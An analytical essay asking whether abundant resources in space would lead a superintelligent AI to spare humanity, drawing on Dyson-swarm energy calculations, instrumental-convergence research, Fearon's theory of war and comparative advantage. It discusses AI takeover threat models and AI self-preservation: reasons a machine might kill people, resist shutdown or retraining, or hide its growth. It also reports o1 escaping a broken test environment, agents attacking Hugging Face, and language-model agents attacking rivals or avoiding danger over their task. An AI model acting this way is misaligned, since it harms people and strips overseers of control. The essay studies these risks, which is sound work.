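A *Dyson swarm* is a set of collectors that orbit the Sun and capture most of its light. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how quickly an automated industry could build one, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into space, where factories turn it into mirrors and engines that beam more power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors are one-third efficient, that a tenth of the power goes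 into launching material, that half the material is usable, and that each batch takes five years to process. Under these assumptions, Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

Under these assumptions, a new square metre of mirror would take about three days to supply the energy to launch the material for another one. The five years in the factory are therefore the main delay, and faster factories would shorten the project a lot. Even with that delay, the available power would double about every seven months on average.

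This swarm would orbit the Sun at Mercury's distance, inside the Earth's orbit. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that the living world would freeze once an AI wrapped the Sun like this. He is probably wrong about the cold, though right that most life would die. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a Dyson sphere must radiate all the energy it consumes as waste heat, unless the energy leaves the system in another form, such as radio waves. If the heat left evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared. The Earth would be dark and plants would die, but the oceans might stay liquid.

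The obvious remedy is to leave a gap in the swarm. For the whole Sun to be visible from the Earth, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth. That is about 14 millionths of the swarm, or 30,000 times the Earth's share of the light, which is 4.5 parts in ten billion. Most of the light that came through would miss the Earth. Machines could catch it with more collectors further out, but they would have to build those too.

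Even with the gap, the Earth would overheat, because it would get its normal sunlight plus roughly the same amount of energy again as infrared from the rest of the swarm. A simple energy balance puts the warming at about 50 °C. To prevent it, machines would have to point their radiators away from the Earth or put a heat shield in front of it. Either would be a small job compared with building the swarm. A mature machine civilisation could therefore keep the Earth habitable using very little of its resources, but it would have to do so deliberately.

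Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studies a swarm made of solar panels, which have to stay cool to work well. He finds that life on Earth could continue only if the swarm extended beyond the Earth's orbit, and that even then the planet would warm. A complete swarm near the Earth's orbit would heat the planet by 140 °C, according to Business Today's *Kardashev’s Curse?*. Peters also describes a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would supply 4 per cent of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. He based that design on how much material the solar system contains, so the other 96 per cent is not power that machines would give up for the Earth's sake.

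### The first factories

All this applies to machines that already have industry in space. While their factories were still on Earth, they could not use the sunlight that misses the planet.

How much machines would gain from burning living matter depends on the stage they have reached. Soares points out that an indifferent AI can use both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as it gets more energy from burning living things than it spends on gathering them. He puts the energy from a square metre of biosphere at about ten times what a square metre of sunlight provides in a day, but says that the figure is from memory and that he has not done the calculation for years.

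The figure is about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land, and burning them would release about 2 × 10²² joules. That equals the sunlight that reaches the world's land in nine or ten days. It is also about 30 years of humanity's current energy use, which would make forests an attractive fuel for a young machine industry. But an industry 60 times the size of today's would use that much energy in seven months, and the Sun gives off as much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

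Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* that the energy in the biosphere is negligible. He thinks damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth is a much bigger danger, and a more plausible one than a Dyson swarm.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it has driven a car or run a computer. If the energy comes from coal, oil, gas or nuclear reactions, this heat adds to what the Earth gets from the Sun. The Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that if energy use kept growing at the rates of the time, the added heat would be comparable with the Sun's contribution in less than two hundred years. Cleaner power stations would not help, because the problem is the heat itself rather than carbon dioxide.

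Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate how long a planet could stay habitable if energy use kept growing, in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. They put human consumption in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 TW, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight it receives and absorbs the rest, about 120,000 TW. One per cent of that is 1,200 TW, about 60 times what people use now, and energy use would reach it within six doublings. To equal all the absorbed sunlight, energy use would have to grow about 6,000-fold, which takes between 12 and 13 doublings.

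Their formula for the resulting temperature relies on the fact that a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If x is the waste heat divided by the absorbed sunlight, and T is the Earth's present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), then the warming is

T × [(1 + x)^¼ − 1].

With x = 0.01 this gives 288 × 0.0025, or about 0.7 °C. With x = 1 it gives 54 °C, which would raise the average temperature to almost 70 °C. The table shows how soon energy use would reach these levels, starting from 20 TW.

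| Growth of energy use | 1% of absorbed sunlight (0.7 °C warmer) | 10% (7 °C warmer) | 100% (54 °C warmer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 410 years | 640 years | 870 years |
| 3% a year | 140 years | 220 years | 290 years |
| 10% a year | 43 years | 67 years | 91 years |
| Doubling every year | 6 years | 9 years | 12 to 13 years |
| Doubling every month | 6 months | 9 months | 12 to 13 months |

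The top row agrees with Balbi and Lingam's conclusion that a planet becomes uninhabitable within about a thousand years at 1 per cent growth. The bottom rows are more relevant to robots that build more robots. Nobody knows how fast such an industry would grow, but over 12 or 13 doublings, even a large error in the estimate of today's consumption would hardly change the dates.

The temperatures in the table are probably too low, because the formula holds the atmosphere constant, whereas warmer air contains more water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula on the heat that American and western European industry might produce by 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. At the lowest level in the table, waste heat equals 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight and adds 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the 2.7 watts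 that human greenhouse gases add now.

Solar panels on the ground would help somewhat, because most of the light they absorb would have warmed the planet anyway. They add heat only insofar as they are darker than what they cover. If panels reflect 10 per cent of the light where the Earth used to reflect 30 per cent, Balbi and Lingam's formula makes the extra heat 22 per cent of the energy the panels absorb. For panels that turn a quarter of that energy into electricity, this is about 0.9 units of heat per unit of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear power station. Switching from nuclear to solar would therefore let machines double their energy use less than twice for the same heat. At an average yield of 45 watts per square metre over day and night, generating 1,200 TW would take 27 million square kilometres of panels, nearly the area of Africa.

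The heat would affect machines too, since chips and solar panels work better when cool. But chips routinely run at temperatures that would kill a person. Machines could therefore keep running long after crops had failed, and their own need for cooling would not make them limit the heat in time to save us.

### What a delay would cost

Machines could keep the Earth habitable through this phase by limiting their industry here and expanding in space instead. This would mainly delay their growth. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping humans physically alive would slow the industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks it would take probably well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually use. Christiano thinks the delay would be "more like a month than a year".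 He guesses that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

Machines would lose resources by waiting, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate and distant galaxies keep passing out of reach, even for a spacecraft that travels at nearly the speed of light. Light that leaves the Earth today can still reach about 20 billion galaxies. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion. It would take five years to lose a billionth and less than two days to lose a trillionth, so Christiano's range corresponds to delays of between about two days and five years.

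These proportions stay much the same for any travel speed above about 2 per cent of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that this is not settled. If the expansion stopped accelerating, he would have to recalculate the limits.

A machine civilisation that never left the solar system would lose about as little. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so a month of uncollected sunlight is also about one part in 60 billion of what remains.

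Greenblatt and Christiano give their estimates of the delay without a detailed derivation, but a rough check supports them. Machines would need only enough equipment from the Earth to start an industry in space. Lifting a million tonnes out of the Earth's gravity takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ joules. If only 1 per cent of the energy ended up in the cargo, the launches would use about four days of humanity's present energy consumption. The main constraint would therefore be how fast the machines' factories could multiply, rather than energy. If protecting the climate set the expansion back by one doubling, the delay would be a month for an industry that doubles monthly and a year for one that doubles yearly. A slower industry would lose more time, but would also take longer to overheat the planet.

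Other engineering choices could easily delay the machines more than sparing the Earth would. Armstrong and Sandberg find that launching probes to every galaxy in reach would take at most six hours of the Sun's output, if the self-copying machine inside each probe weighed 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tonnes, as in an older and more cautious design, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, depending on the type of rocket. On Ord's figures, machines delayed by 11,400 years would lose about two millionths of the reachable universe, over 100,000 times as much as they would lose by spending a month on sparing the Earth.

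An impatient machine would lose much more by waiting. Suppose an AI values everything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait. It then loses about 0.08 per cent of everything it hopes to gain from a month's delay, some 50 million times the loss from the shrinking universe. Redwood Research lists such impatience among the reasons a slight wish to keep people alive might not save them. Competition is another, since an AI that waited a month might lose far more than a billionth of its hoped-for gains to a rival that did not.

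Even a tiny fraction of the universe is a lot. Ord notes that we lose about three galaxies for every year of delay, or thousands of stars every second. A machine that delayed itself by a month to spare the Earth would give up billions of stars. Anyone who expects it to spare the Earth because it would still have nearly everything else must also explain why it would want to give up anything at all.

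### The biosphere, people in shelters, or digital copies

Greenblatt distinguishes three things that machines might preserve, and each would require them to give up less than the one before. The first is the Earth as a living planet. The second is people's bodies, which machines could keep alive in shelters even if they wrecked the climate. The third is digital copies of people, or uploads. An upload would be a computer model of someone's brain detailed enough to think as that person does, but nobody can make one yet.

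| What machines keep | Power they would have to leave or supply | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The biosphere | 170,000 TW of sunlight | 4.5 parts in ten billion |
| Eight billion people in shelters | 0.8 TW for their bodies, and perhaps 800 TW with food, air and cooling | 2 parts in a trillion |
| Eight billion digital copies in storage | Almost none | Almost nothing |

The 800 TW for shelters is deliberately generous. It is a thousand times the power the bodies themselves use, but still only about a two-hundredth of what the biosphere receives. Shelters would also save time, because machines could heat the oceans, strip the land and poison the air while the shelters stayed cool. To preserve the biosphere, they would have to restrain their whole industry.

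The copies would take up little room. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 100 terabytes for the connections in one brain. They describe the densest storage they can reasonably imagine, a diamond in which two kinds of carbon atom stand for the ones and zeros. At that density, a diamond of about 130 grams could hold copies of everybody alive. Storing them in DNA, which already exists, would take about 7 kilograms. The power needed to run the copies depends on computers that nobody has designed.

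Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources, and keeping people only as uploads perhaps a trillionth or less. For a machine that could spread across billions of galaxies, nearly all of the loss from preserving the Earth would come from delaying construction, because one planet's sunlight is a tiny share of the light of at least 10²¹ stars. This favours uploads even more, because machines could scan people before the worst of the construction began and then build as fast as they liked.

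Philosophers have long disputed whether a copy would be the same person, and many people would not regard being copied as survival. Greenblatt counts it as death unless the person agrees to it or would agree after thinking it over. Other species would fare worse under either of the options that use fewer resources. A machine with a slight preference for human survival, and none for forests or whales, could satisfy it with shelters or a few kilograms of storage, and the living world outside would be lost.

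## Would abundant resources remove the reasons for conflict?

Schmidhuber expects the abundant resources in space to remove the usual cause of war. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that a spacefaring machine would lose almost nothing by keeping the Earth habitable, but they deny that it would bear even that small loss for something it does not value.

### The billionaire and the $77

Yudkowsky compares the machine to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who has a fortune of about $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is equivalent to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault could send you $77 without noticing, but he won't, because he has no reason to. Yudkowsky argues that a machine with the Sun's whole output would likewise not let sunlight reach the Earth merely because it would lose so little by doing so.

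One objection is that Arnault gives money to charity and would probably pay $77 to save a whole species. Yudkowsky can agree, because Arnault would be paying for something he cares about. Arnault could also fund only about 2.2 billion causes at $77 each, and there are far more possible causes than that. A machine that gave away small sums at random would be unlikely to pick life on one particular planet.

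A weakness of the comparison is that leaving somebody alone, unlike sending them $77, usually takes no action. Schmidhuber's ants survive because killing them all would be more trouble than it is worth. Whether the Earth is more like the ants or the $77 depends on what the machine is building. If it moved its industry into space early and kept it small, it could spare the Earth by doing nothing. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and direct its waste heat elsewhere, and would need a reason to do so.

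### Why an indifferent machine might kill

*Indifference* here means giving no weight to whether living things survive, not wishing them harm. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that the danger comes from people's need for scarce resources that AIs may have other uses for, and dismissed the idea of a robot rebellion driven by resentment.

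As Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?*, such a machine can use both the Sun and the biosphere, so the Sun's size gives it no reason to leave forests standing. He also argues that the machine would have a defensive reason to kill people, since people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing everybody would be easier for the machine than watching them forever or building all its equipment to withstand whatever they created next.

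Christiano replied in the same discussion that even a moderately advanced machine civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to protect itself and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance that people would seriously inconvenience it. Carl Shulman, another researcher, added that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's body. These replies are convincing for a machine that already has abundant resources, but less so for a new one with few computers to spare. Christiano himself thinks that weak AIs are more likely to kill people in order to win a conflict.

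The argument from indifference shows that abundance alone would not protect life on Earth. If a machine gives no weight to living things, gains anything by using up the Earth, and risks nothing by doing so, it will use up the Earth however rich it is. Soares acknowledges that this does not show that machines will be indifferent, and he argues for that separately. The argument also fails for a machine that has nothing to gain from the Earth or that would run a risk by taking it.

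### Goals that can be satisfied

How much a machine gains from more resources depends on whether its goal can be fully satisfied. Suppose a machine could collect all the Sun's light and has to decide whether to include the 4.5 parts in ten billion that fall on the Earth. The table scores each outcome from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best outcome the machine could achieve. The figures in the last row are invented.

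| The machine's goal | Score if it spares the Earth | Score if it takes the Earth | Gain from taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one laboratory running, which needs 1 TW | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do as many calculations as possible | 0.99999999955 | 1 | 0.00000000045 |
| Keep the laboratory running, when people might destroy it | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

The machine in the top row needs 1 TW and the Sun gives off about 380 trillion TW, so it doesn't need the Earth's sunlight. If taking that sunlight were even slightly inconvenient, the machine would leave the planet alone. It would also have no reason to surround the Sun.

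The machine in the middle row always gains from more power, even if each addition is less useful to it than the one before. For example, if every doubling of its power were worth the same amount, the last half-billionth would be worth very little, but more than nothing.

The bottom row shows that a machine with a modest goal can still have a reason to kill people. This machine also needs only 1 TW, but it estimates a one in 10,000 chance that people will destroy the laboratory. Killing them could reduce that chance to one in 100,000. It gains 200,000 times as much from this as the calculating machine gains from the Earth's sunlight. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes the related point that a machine that only has to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it might go on using resources to check.

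The best version of the abundance argument is that the same arithmetic can favour peace. For the calculating machine, attacking people is a bad idea if the attack carries more than about a one-in-two-billion chance of losing everything. A machine with the rest of the solar system within reach would be foolish to take even a small risk for one planet's sunlight.

Abundant resources might come too late to prevent conflict. People could endanger the machine mainly at the beginning, when the risk of being shut down would matter far more to it than sunlight. By the time it had the resources of space, people might no longer be able to endanger it, so caution would not keep it from harming them.

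### Would a contented machine last?

Yudkowsky argues that even if people built a machine whose goals could be satisfied, developers would go on to build others. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and never bothered anyone, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that cure cancer and make scientific discoveries, and they train them on harder and harder problems. He thinks this training rewards persistence.

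His example is a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The computer o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a fault in the surrounding test system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and made that copy output the answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were similarly persistent and did much more damage.

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI satisfied with any good-enough result might build a successor that never stops trying to improve on it. The successor's result would also be good enough, so the first AI would accept it. Similarly, a lazy person with tireless servants might find that using them was the easiest way to get things done.

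The argument about companies is stronger than the one about lazy machines, though it applies only while people still choose which AIs to build. A lazy machine accepts any good-enough plan, so it has no particular reason to build a successor, and it has a reason not to if the successor might take its resources. Once machines are free, an ambitious one would also have to overcome the contented ones, and whether it could depends on how many machines there are and how evenly matched they are.

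*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises the different objection that these scenarios assume a machine with one overriding goal. On this view, having many values helps an intelligent being stay adaptable in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to discard them. Yudkowsky also expects training to produce a jumble of goals, but he thinks at least one would probably benefit from ever more energy, which could be enough to make the machine want all of the Sun's energy. By the same reasoning, one goal that slightly favoured living things could be enough to make it spare them, since it would gain so little from the Earth.

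### Do most goals lead to the same means?

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that machines with very different goals would all want resources. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AIs would tend, among other things, to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, and acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless somebody explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

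*The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) combined this idea with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to calculate digits of π. It would still have a use for more computers and electricity, and it could not calculate anything if somebody switched it off. So people might be able to predict some of what it would do without knowing its final goal.

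The critics mostly accept that resources are useful. They question how much follows from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that they would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last claim implies catastrophe, and it does not follow from the others. Thorstad says he could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may care at least a little about people abroad.

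These examples show why wanting power need not lead to catastrophe, but they don't answer the argument from indifference. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about others, which an indifferent machine would not do. The examples give reasons to doubt that machines will be indifferent, but they don't show how an indifferent machine would act.

#### Counting goals

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour seeking power. Suppose a machine can be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal gives each of the ten outcomes a random value, being switched off will have the highest value only one time in ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They conjectured that machines would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense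 of others.

Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts the outcomes. In his example, the machine cannot switch off but can enter a "Dreamland", where it can move between 90 harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, but can never leave. Dreamland then contains 90 of the 99 outcomes, so about 91 per cent of random goals favour going there. Nobody thinks this would solve the problem of dangerous AI. A sensible machine would treat the 90 states as much the same, but if so, counting the outcomes of staying switched on doesn't show much either.

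Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence would have random desires, and asks what it would probably do. In a single decision between two plans, it is equally likely to prefer either one. With more options or a series of decisions, Gallow finds that it tends to prefer plans that leave less to chance, plans that keep its desires unchanged, and plans that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. For example, a machine that only wants to bring you a quart of milk quickly would waste time by gathering resources first.

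The result about single decisions is a weak objection, because resources are useful mainly for what they make possible later. In a series of decisions, more energy and matter will often mean more choices, so the bias towards choices will often be a bias towards resources. Gallow replies that a bias towards choices need not be a bias towards resources. A world without people might offer a machine fewer choices, because other agents keep presenting it with new ones. And a machine may be more likely to do something than chance would suggest, but still unlikely to do it.

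In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) agrees that power is useful for most goals, but shows that people often cannot tell which of two options gives a machine more power without knowing something about its goals. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the machine rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

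A machine whose goals allow every outcome except one terrible one should choose A, which lets it avoid that outcome for certain, whereas B leaves a 1 in 12 chance of it. A machine whose goals allow only one outcome should choose B, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of that outcome, compared with 11 per cent under A. The first machine would be safe for people to live alongside as long as its terrible outcome was not something they might cause, such as its being switched off.

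Tarsney expects the thesis to predict behaviour best when a machine has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Almost any machine that tries to maximise something would have reason to seek such power, unless seeking it had serious drawbacks or the machine's prospects were already very good without it. Abundance could weaken that reason, because a machine that could settle other star systems peacefully might already have excellent prospects. But even excellent prospects would not give a machine a reason to leave the Earth alone if it could take the Earth without losing anything.

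Two more papers question the logic of the thesis. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, which philosophers have not settled. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require a machine to keep its goals. If they are right, a machine might give up its ambitions, but also any friendliness to life.

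#### Evidence from language models

Future machines will get their goals from training rather than at random, so it matters which goals training produces. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that language models understand more of what people want than the machines in older thought experiments did. But a model may say the right thing in a conversation and act differently when it has a task to complete, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests.

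Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether training strengthens such tendencies. They gave a small language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the same 76 scenarios at each of 16 stages of its training. Most of these stages came from reinforcement learning on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The scenarios were on topics such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether the answers showed power-seeking reasoning.

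The share of power-seeking answers was 25.0 per cent before these stages of training, peaked at 46.1 per cent early in the reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8 per cent in the finished model. At least in this case, more training of this kind did not steadily make the model more power-seeking.

The exact percentages are uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only about 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The test also measured what the model wrote when it had no real power to gain. It gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always pushes in one direction, but provides little evidence about a superintelligence.

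### Why wars happen even when both sides lose

A machine and humanity might fight even if both would do better under peace. War destroys things, so there should always be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose a machine has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war against humanity, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 5 per cent of what they are fighting over. The machine can expect 90 − 5 = 85 per cent from fighting, and people can expect 10 − 5 = 5 per cent. Any peaceful deal that gives the machine between 85 and 95 per cent is better for both. Making the prize bigger does not change these percentages. Fearon gives three reasons why the two sides might fight anyway, and abundance affects each differently.

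**Hidden information.** Even with abundant resources, each side would know things about its own strength that the other did not, and would have reasons to lie about them. If people wrongly believed they had a 60 per cent chance of winning, they would expect 55 per cent from a war and refuse anything less. The machine would still insist on 85 per cent, so no deal could satisfy both sides. The machine could try to prove its strength, but a demonstration might show people how to stop it. People would have the same problem if they had a secret way to shut it down.

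A deal may fail because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later, which is called a commitment problem. Suppose that people have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war against the machine this year, but the machine is growing and will have a 90 per cent chance of winning next year. Suppose also that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 5 per cent of the disputed resources. If people fight now, they can expect 65 per cent of the resources. If they wait, the machine will be able to insist on at least 85 per cent, which leaves them no more than 15. The machine might promise to be generous, but nobody could enforce the promise once it was stronger. People who care mainly about the long term would therefore do better to attack now. The machine can work this out too, so it has a reason to attack first or to hide its growth.

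Human promises to the machine have the same problem. A developer might promise never to switch it off, but a new owner or government could break that promise.

Abundance could make the commitment problem worse. A machine with factories in space could grow far more quickly than people on Earth, so people would have more to fear from waiting. On the other hand, the machine would lose very little by keeping a promise to spare the Earth, so the promise would be easier to believe, provided the machine had some reason to keep it.

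**Indivisible goods.** Some things are hard to divide. People and machines on Earth would share one atmosphere, which cannot both stay cool enough for crops and absorb the waste heat of unlimited industry. Fearon doubted that such cases often cause wars, because one side can usually compensate the other with something else. Schmidhuber's argument is strongest here, since a machine that gave up the Earth could have nearly everything else. The power to switch the machine off is harder to divide, because people either have it or they don't, and no amount of resources in space would compensate a machine that had been permanently shut down.

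Fearon's reasoning applies while each side can still hurt the other. A machine that could destroy humanity without losing anything would not need a deal, so any reason to spare people would have to come from its own goals.

### Experiments with scarce food

Several researchers have put AI agents into simple artificial worlds to see whether scarcity makes them fight. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In their game Gathering, two agents earned a point for each apple they collected, and new apples appeared after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam at the other, and two hits removed the target from the game for a while. This earned the attacker no points but left it more apples to collect.

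The agents began with no strategy and learned by playing many thousands of times. They mostly left each other alone when apples grew back quickly, but learned to fire much more often when apples were scarce, as Schmidhuber would predict. But agents with larger neural networks, which could learn more complex strategies, were more aggressive than agents with smaller ones.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a similar experiment with language models. The agents lived on a grid, used energy to act, and died when it ran out. They could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack one another, and the researchers did not tell them to survive. When food was plentiful, the agents often shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, agents based on some of the strongest models attacked in more than 80 per cent of cases.

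Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from behind a deadly poison zone. All of them obeyed when there was no poison, but as few as 33 per cent did when there was. This suggests that language models can act as if they wanted to survive even when it interferes with their task. They may have learned this from stories and other human writing, in which characters usually try to stay alive.

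Both experiments support the claim that agents attack more when resources are scarce than when they are plentiful. The results apply only partly to superintelligent machines, because the agents in the experiments could not do much with a surplus. An agent in Gathering can pick up only so many apples in a given time, so once apples are plentiful it gains little by removing its rival. It is like the machine that needs only 1 TW. A machine that can build more factories and copies of itself could use any amount of energy, so it might never have enough.

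The agents were also rivals of roughly equal strength that wanted the same food. Soares worries about a machine that destroys much weaker beings while pursuing something else. To test that, researchers would need a world where agents could grow without limit, could harm bystanders by accident, and would have to give up a little growth to avoid harming them.

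## Would trade or law protect people?

A machine that gave no weight to living things might still leave people alone if it gained more by cooperating with them than by removing them. People might have something to sell that the machine wanted. Or machines might keep a system of law for their own benefit, and the law might cover people too.

### Comparative advantage

*Comparative advantage* is the economic result that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each eat 30 hotdogs and 30 buns a day. Freedonia's workers are faster at making both.

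| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 hotdogs and 30 buns without trade | 18 + 8 = 26 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| To end up with 30 of each by trading | 25 | 45 |

To trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Each country now has its 30 buns and 30 hotdogs. Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

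This works because Sylvania gives up fewer buns to make a hotdog. In the time each country needs to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog benefits both countries, and they trade at 2. If machines are like Freedonia and people are like Sylvania, there seems to be work for people no matter how good the machines become.

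### What if Freedonia takes the land?

The theorem of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade, assuming that both countries continue to exist and that neither can seize the other's land. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage did not save horses once there were cars, or stop Europeans from taking Native Americans' land.

A small extension of his example shows why. Suppose Freedonia drives out the Sylvanians and settles their land with its own workers, who together work the same 50 hours a day. At Freedonia's speed, they need 26 hours to make 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for themselves. Freedonia gets the other 24 hours of work.

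Trade saved Freedonia only one hour. Even at 1.5 buns per hotdog, the best rate for Freedonia that Sylvania would accept, trade would save it no more than four hours, because the Sylvanians can make at most 50 hotdogs in their 50 hours and eat 30 of them. Taking the land is worth 20 hours a day more than the best possible trade. If a war used up 2,000 hours of work, Freedonia would recover them in 100 days.

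Freedonia would need spare workers for this. A human country might take a generation to raise them, but software can copy itself as fast as it can get computers. But trade could easily be the better choice if war would ruin the land or if Freedonia might lose.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the sunlight that falls on the Earth, which he compared to $77 of a billionaire's fortune. To buy that sunlight from a machine, people would have to use it to make something the machine valued more than what the machine could make with the same light. He thinks it would be odd if people could do that.

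### What people could still sell

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, are more hopeful about human work. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in legal fees. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, although Alice is faster, because half an hour of her own time is worth more than Betty's fee.

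An AI might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is better than people at everything. If it is short of computing power, it might hire people to maintain its servers rather than use some of that power to steer repair robots. In return, it could give them something that takes little computing power to produce, such as vaccine formulas.

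But Alice can't copy herself. If she could make a copy that did her tax return for $100 and then vanished, she would pay Betty no more than $100. If Betty needed $150 to live on, trade would still be possible, but Betty would starve. Comparative advantage guarantees a price at which both sides gain, but that price may be too low for a person to live on.

People's safety depends on whether they use up the resource that machines are short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so keeping them alive wouldn't worsen a shortage of chips. But they do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that a machine short of energy would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

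A rough calculation shows how high the price of food might go. Growing one person's food takes about 10 kilowatts of sunlight, because crops store so little of the light they receive. Solar panels that turned a fifth of the same light into electricity would supply 2 kilowatts, enough to run an electric kettle continuously. A person could outbid machines for the farmland only if that person's work were worth more to the machines than the electricity.

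Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI could end an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors, after which chips would be the scarce resource again. That might hold for a while, but machines with plenty of energy would have a reason to build more chip factories. On Earth, they would eventually reach limits on land and waste heat that people need them to respect. Cheap energy in space might relieve that pressure, but it would also lower the cost for machines to build robots that could do the remaining human jobs.

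### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein mainly argue that trade could prevent a war. They consider misaligned AIs that can plan around what others will do and are strong enough that they might win a fight with humanity, but might also lose.

Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI cannot pursue its goals after being deleted or retrained, so it has a reason to resist. The developer gets all the benefit of replacing it, but everybody shares the risk that it will fight back.

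Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. To "attack" is to try to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, which for humans includes switching an AI off or retraining it. The first number in each cell is what the AIs get, and the second is what humans get.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
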